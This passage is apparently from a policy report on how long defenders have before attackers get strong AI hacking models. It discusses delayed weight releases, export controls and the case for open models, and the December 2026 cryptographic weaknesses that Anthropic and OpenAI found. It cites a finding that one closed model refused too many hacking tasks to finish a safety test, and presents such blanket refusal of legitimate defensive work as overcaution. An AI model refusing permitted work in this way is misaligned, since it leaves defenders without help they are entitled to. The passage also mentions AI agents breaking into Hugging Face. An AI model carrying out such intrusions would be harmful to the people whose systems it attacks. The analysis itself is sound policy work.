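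In the long run, IAPS wants software makers to remove more flaws before they ship. The U.S. government could require this in its contracts, and grants could pay for rewriting open-source programs in safer languages. Large programs take years to rewrite, so that would help more with the next lag than the current one.

### Measures that make the lag longer

Hospitals and software makers can do most of the things above without anyone's permission, but making the lag longer depends mostly on AI companies and governments.

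#### Delaying the release of weights

Z.ai gave defenders a short head start with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments during the roughly two weeks between announcing it on 14 August and publishing its weights.

A browser maker that ships updates every week can fix some flaws in two weeks, but that is far too short for a hospital that needs two months to start fixing them. A delay of about 90 days would match researchers' usual deadline for publishing a flaw. Z.ai would then have published the weights in mid-November, and its partners could have fixed much more.

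The objection is that a delay would have hurt Z.ai and helped a competitor. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which might have ended the head start even if Z.ai had waited. A long delay therefore works only if all the leading open-weight developers accept one, and no rule requires them to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones. Graham Webster of Stanford says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on hacking.

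#### Protecting weights and limiting distillation

Better security at the laboratories mainly reduces the risk that state hackers get a capability unexpectedly early, since leaks matter most in the first few months. IAPS wants Congress to work with laboratories and data centres against theft and disloyal insiders. Tighter controls slow research because they also get in the way of staff. They help more against China than against North Korea.

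Limits on distillation might add anywhere from nothing to six months to the lag, and probably less than three. They also subject honest customers to identity checks and filters. Z.ai also trains its models in ways that a ban on copying American models wouldn't stop. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had AI agents build practice environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals. A separate grader checked that each task was solvable and scored the results.

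IAPS also proposes stricter export controls, including checks on where advanced chips end up and who rents them through cloud services. Some evidence supports this. AISI found that giving models ten times as many tokens improved their performance in simulated attacks by up to 59 percent, so hackers with less computing power get less from the same model. But a successful attack on Firefox cost about $1,000, and no export control can keep $1,000 of computing away from a group that stole billions from Binance. Chip controls might do more to slow the companies that train open-weight models than the hackers who use them.

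### The case that open models help defenders

All the measures that lengthen the lag rest on the assumption that keeping a strong model from the public helps defenders overall, which supporters of open models dispute. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, The Next Web reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more.

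Closed models can be hard for defenders to use because their safeguards can block defensive work along with attacks. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that it couldn't finish the test, while GLM-5.2 refused none. Outsiders checking their own software may run into the same refusals as criminals. AISI adds that organisations can run open models without sending any data to the provider, and that the provider can't change or withdraw a model they depend on. These advantages matter to a bank that won't send its source code to another company, and to any defender outside Glasswing.

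Lambert argues more broadly that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. He accepts that the current flood of serious flaws is a strain. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were overstretched in October, and Lambert takes their extra work as a sign that the system is coping.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, which is the same difference in speed that appears in the planning inequality. Publishing a model lets every defender start at once, but it also ends the lag that day because attackers get the model too. Hugging Face had engineers skilled enough to use GLM-5.2 during an attack. A school district with one technician can do little with a published model to defend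 itself, though attackers can use the model against it.

Giving a model to defenders some months before publishing its weights would keep much of the benefit Delangue describes. But it would leave out defenders the developer doesn't know or trust, such as volunteers in countries it has no dealings with. Excluding them is easier to accept for 90 days than permanently.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

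On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments, messages and web traffic secret (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect post-quantum standards, newer methods that the U.S. standards agency NIST chose to resist future quantum computers.

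The companies tried to lengthen the lag and to prepare during it. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and kept their methods and exact discovery dates secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. To prepare, they moved up their own switch to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

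#### Whether there is enough time

The government and the laboratories had been discussing the problem since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The NSA didn't warn the public until 2 December, when it told operators of national security systems to speed up their switch. If the laboratories made the discoveries in August, everyone who hadn't been told lost about four months before starting. Anthropic and OpenAI may need almost seven more months to finish, which would be about eleven months after the discoveries. Most organisations have far fewer engineers and may take longer.

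Nobody outside knows whether eleven months is short enough. VandeHei reports that the laboratories have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. North Korea has much less computing power, which suggests a long lag. But two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and Google also reported some progress. If rivals with similar models tend to make similar discoveries, other laboratories may not be far behind. They also learned from the public warnings that there was something to find.

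For some information the deadline is already tighter. Adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can read it later, the NSA warned in the advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. For such data, the inequality gets another term:

*years the data must stay secret + delay before starting + time to fix < lag*

A medical record that must stay private for ten years passes this test only if the lag is longer than ten years. Organisations should therefore switch the systems that carry long-lived secrets first. Switching can't protect data an adversary has already recorded.

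#### Whether to pause the research

The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this when Faisal (2026) described the report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the laboratories complied. He writes that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

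The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in the statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to repair systems already in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that people come to trust cryptography because it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography. Fortune disclosed this beside the article.

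The officials fear theft, while Goldwasser's argument concerns independent discovery. A pause would leave a thief with less to steal, but it wouldn't stop another laboratory from finding the same weakness, and defenders would learn later which systems to replace. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support Goldwasser, because they suggest that independent discovery is quick among frontier laboratories. The case for a pause would be stronger if finding the weaknesses took a rare combination of model and computing power, but the companies haven't said whether it did.

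#### What the secrecy cost

Neither the companies nor the government has named the standards affected, or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the resulting fears that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two of the most widely used methods, were badly compromised, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using those two methods needed replacing. UK officials said there was "no immediate threat". The experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

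A second discovery made the recommended fix seem unsafe too. On 30 November Anthropic had published AI-found results about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Goldwasser thinks the new attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. The NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the methods affected.

Secrecy about a cryptographic weakness probably does less harm than secrecy about an ordinary software flaw. A company can't repair a flaw without knowing which of its programs has it, but the advice on cryptography is to switch to post-quantum methods, whichever older standard is weak. The missing details mostly make it harder to decide how much to spend and what to switch first.

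The NSA also wants organisations to build in crypto-agility, the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the whole system (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). That takes extra work now, but it shortens the time needed to fix later weaknesses, including any that AI finds in the post-quantum methods.

By the first half of 2027, it will be partly clear whether the restriction gave defenders enough time. If anyone outside the two companies publishes the same weaknesses before then, secrecy will have given even the best-informed defenders too little time. If nobody does, a government may still have found them and kept quiet.
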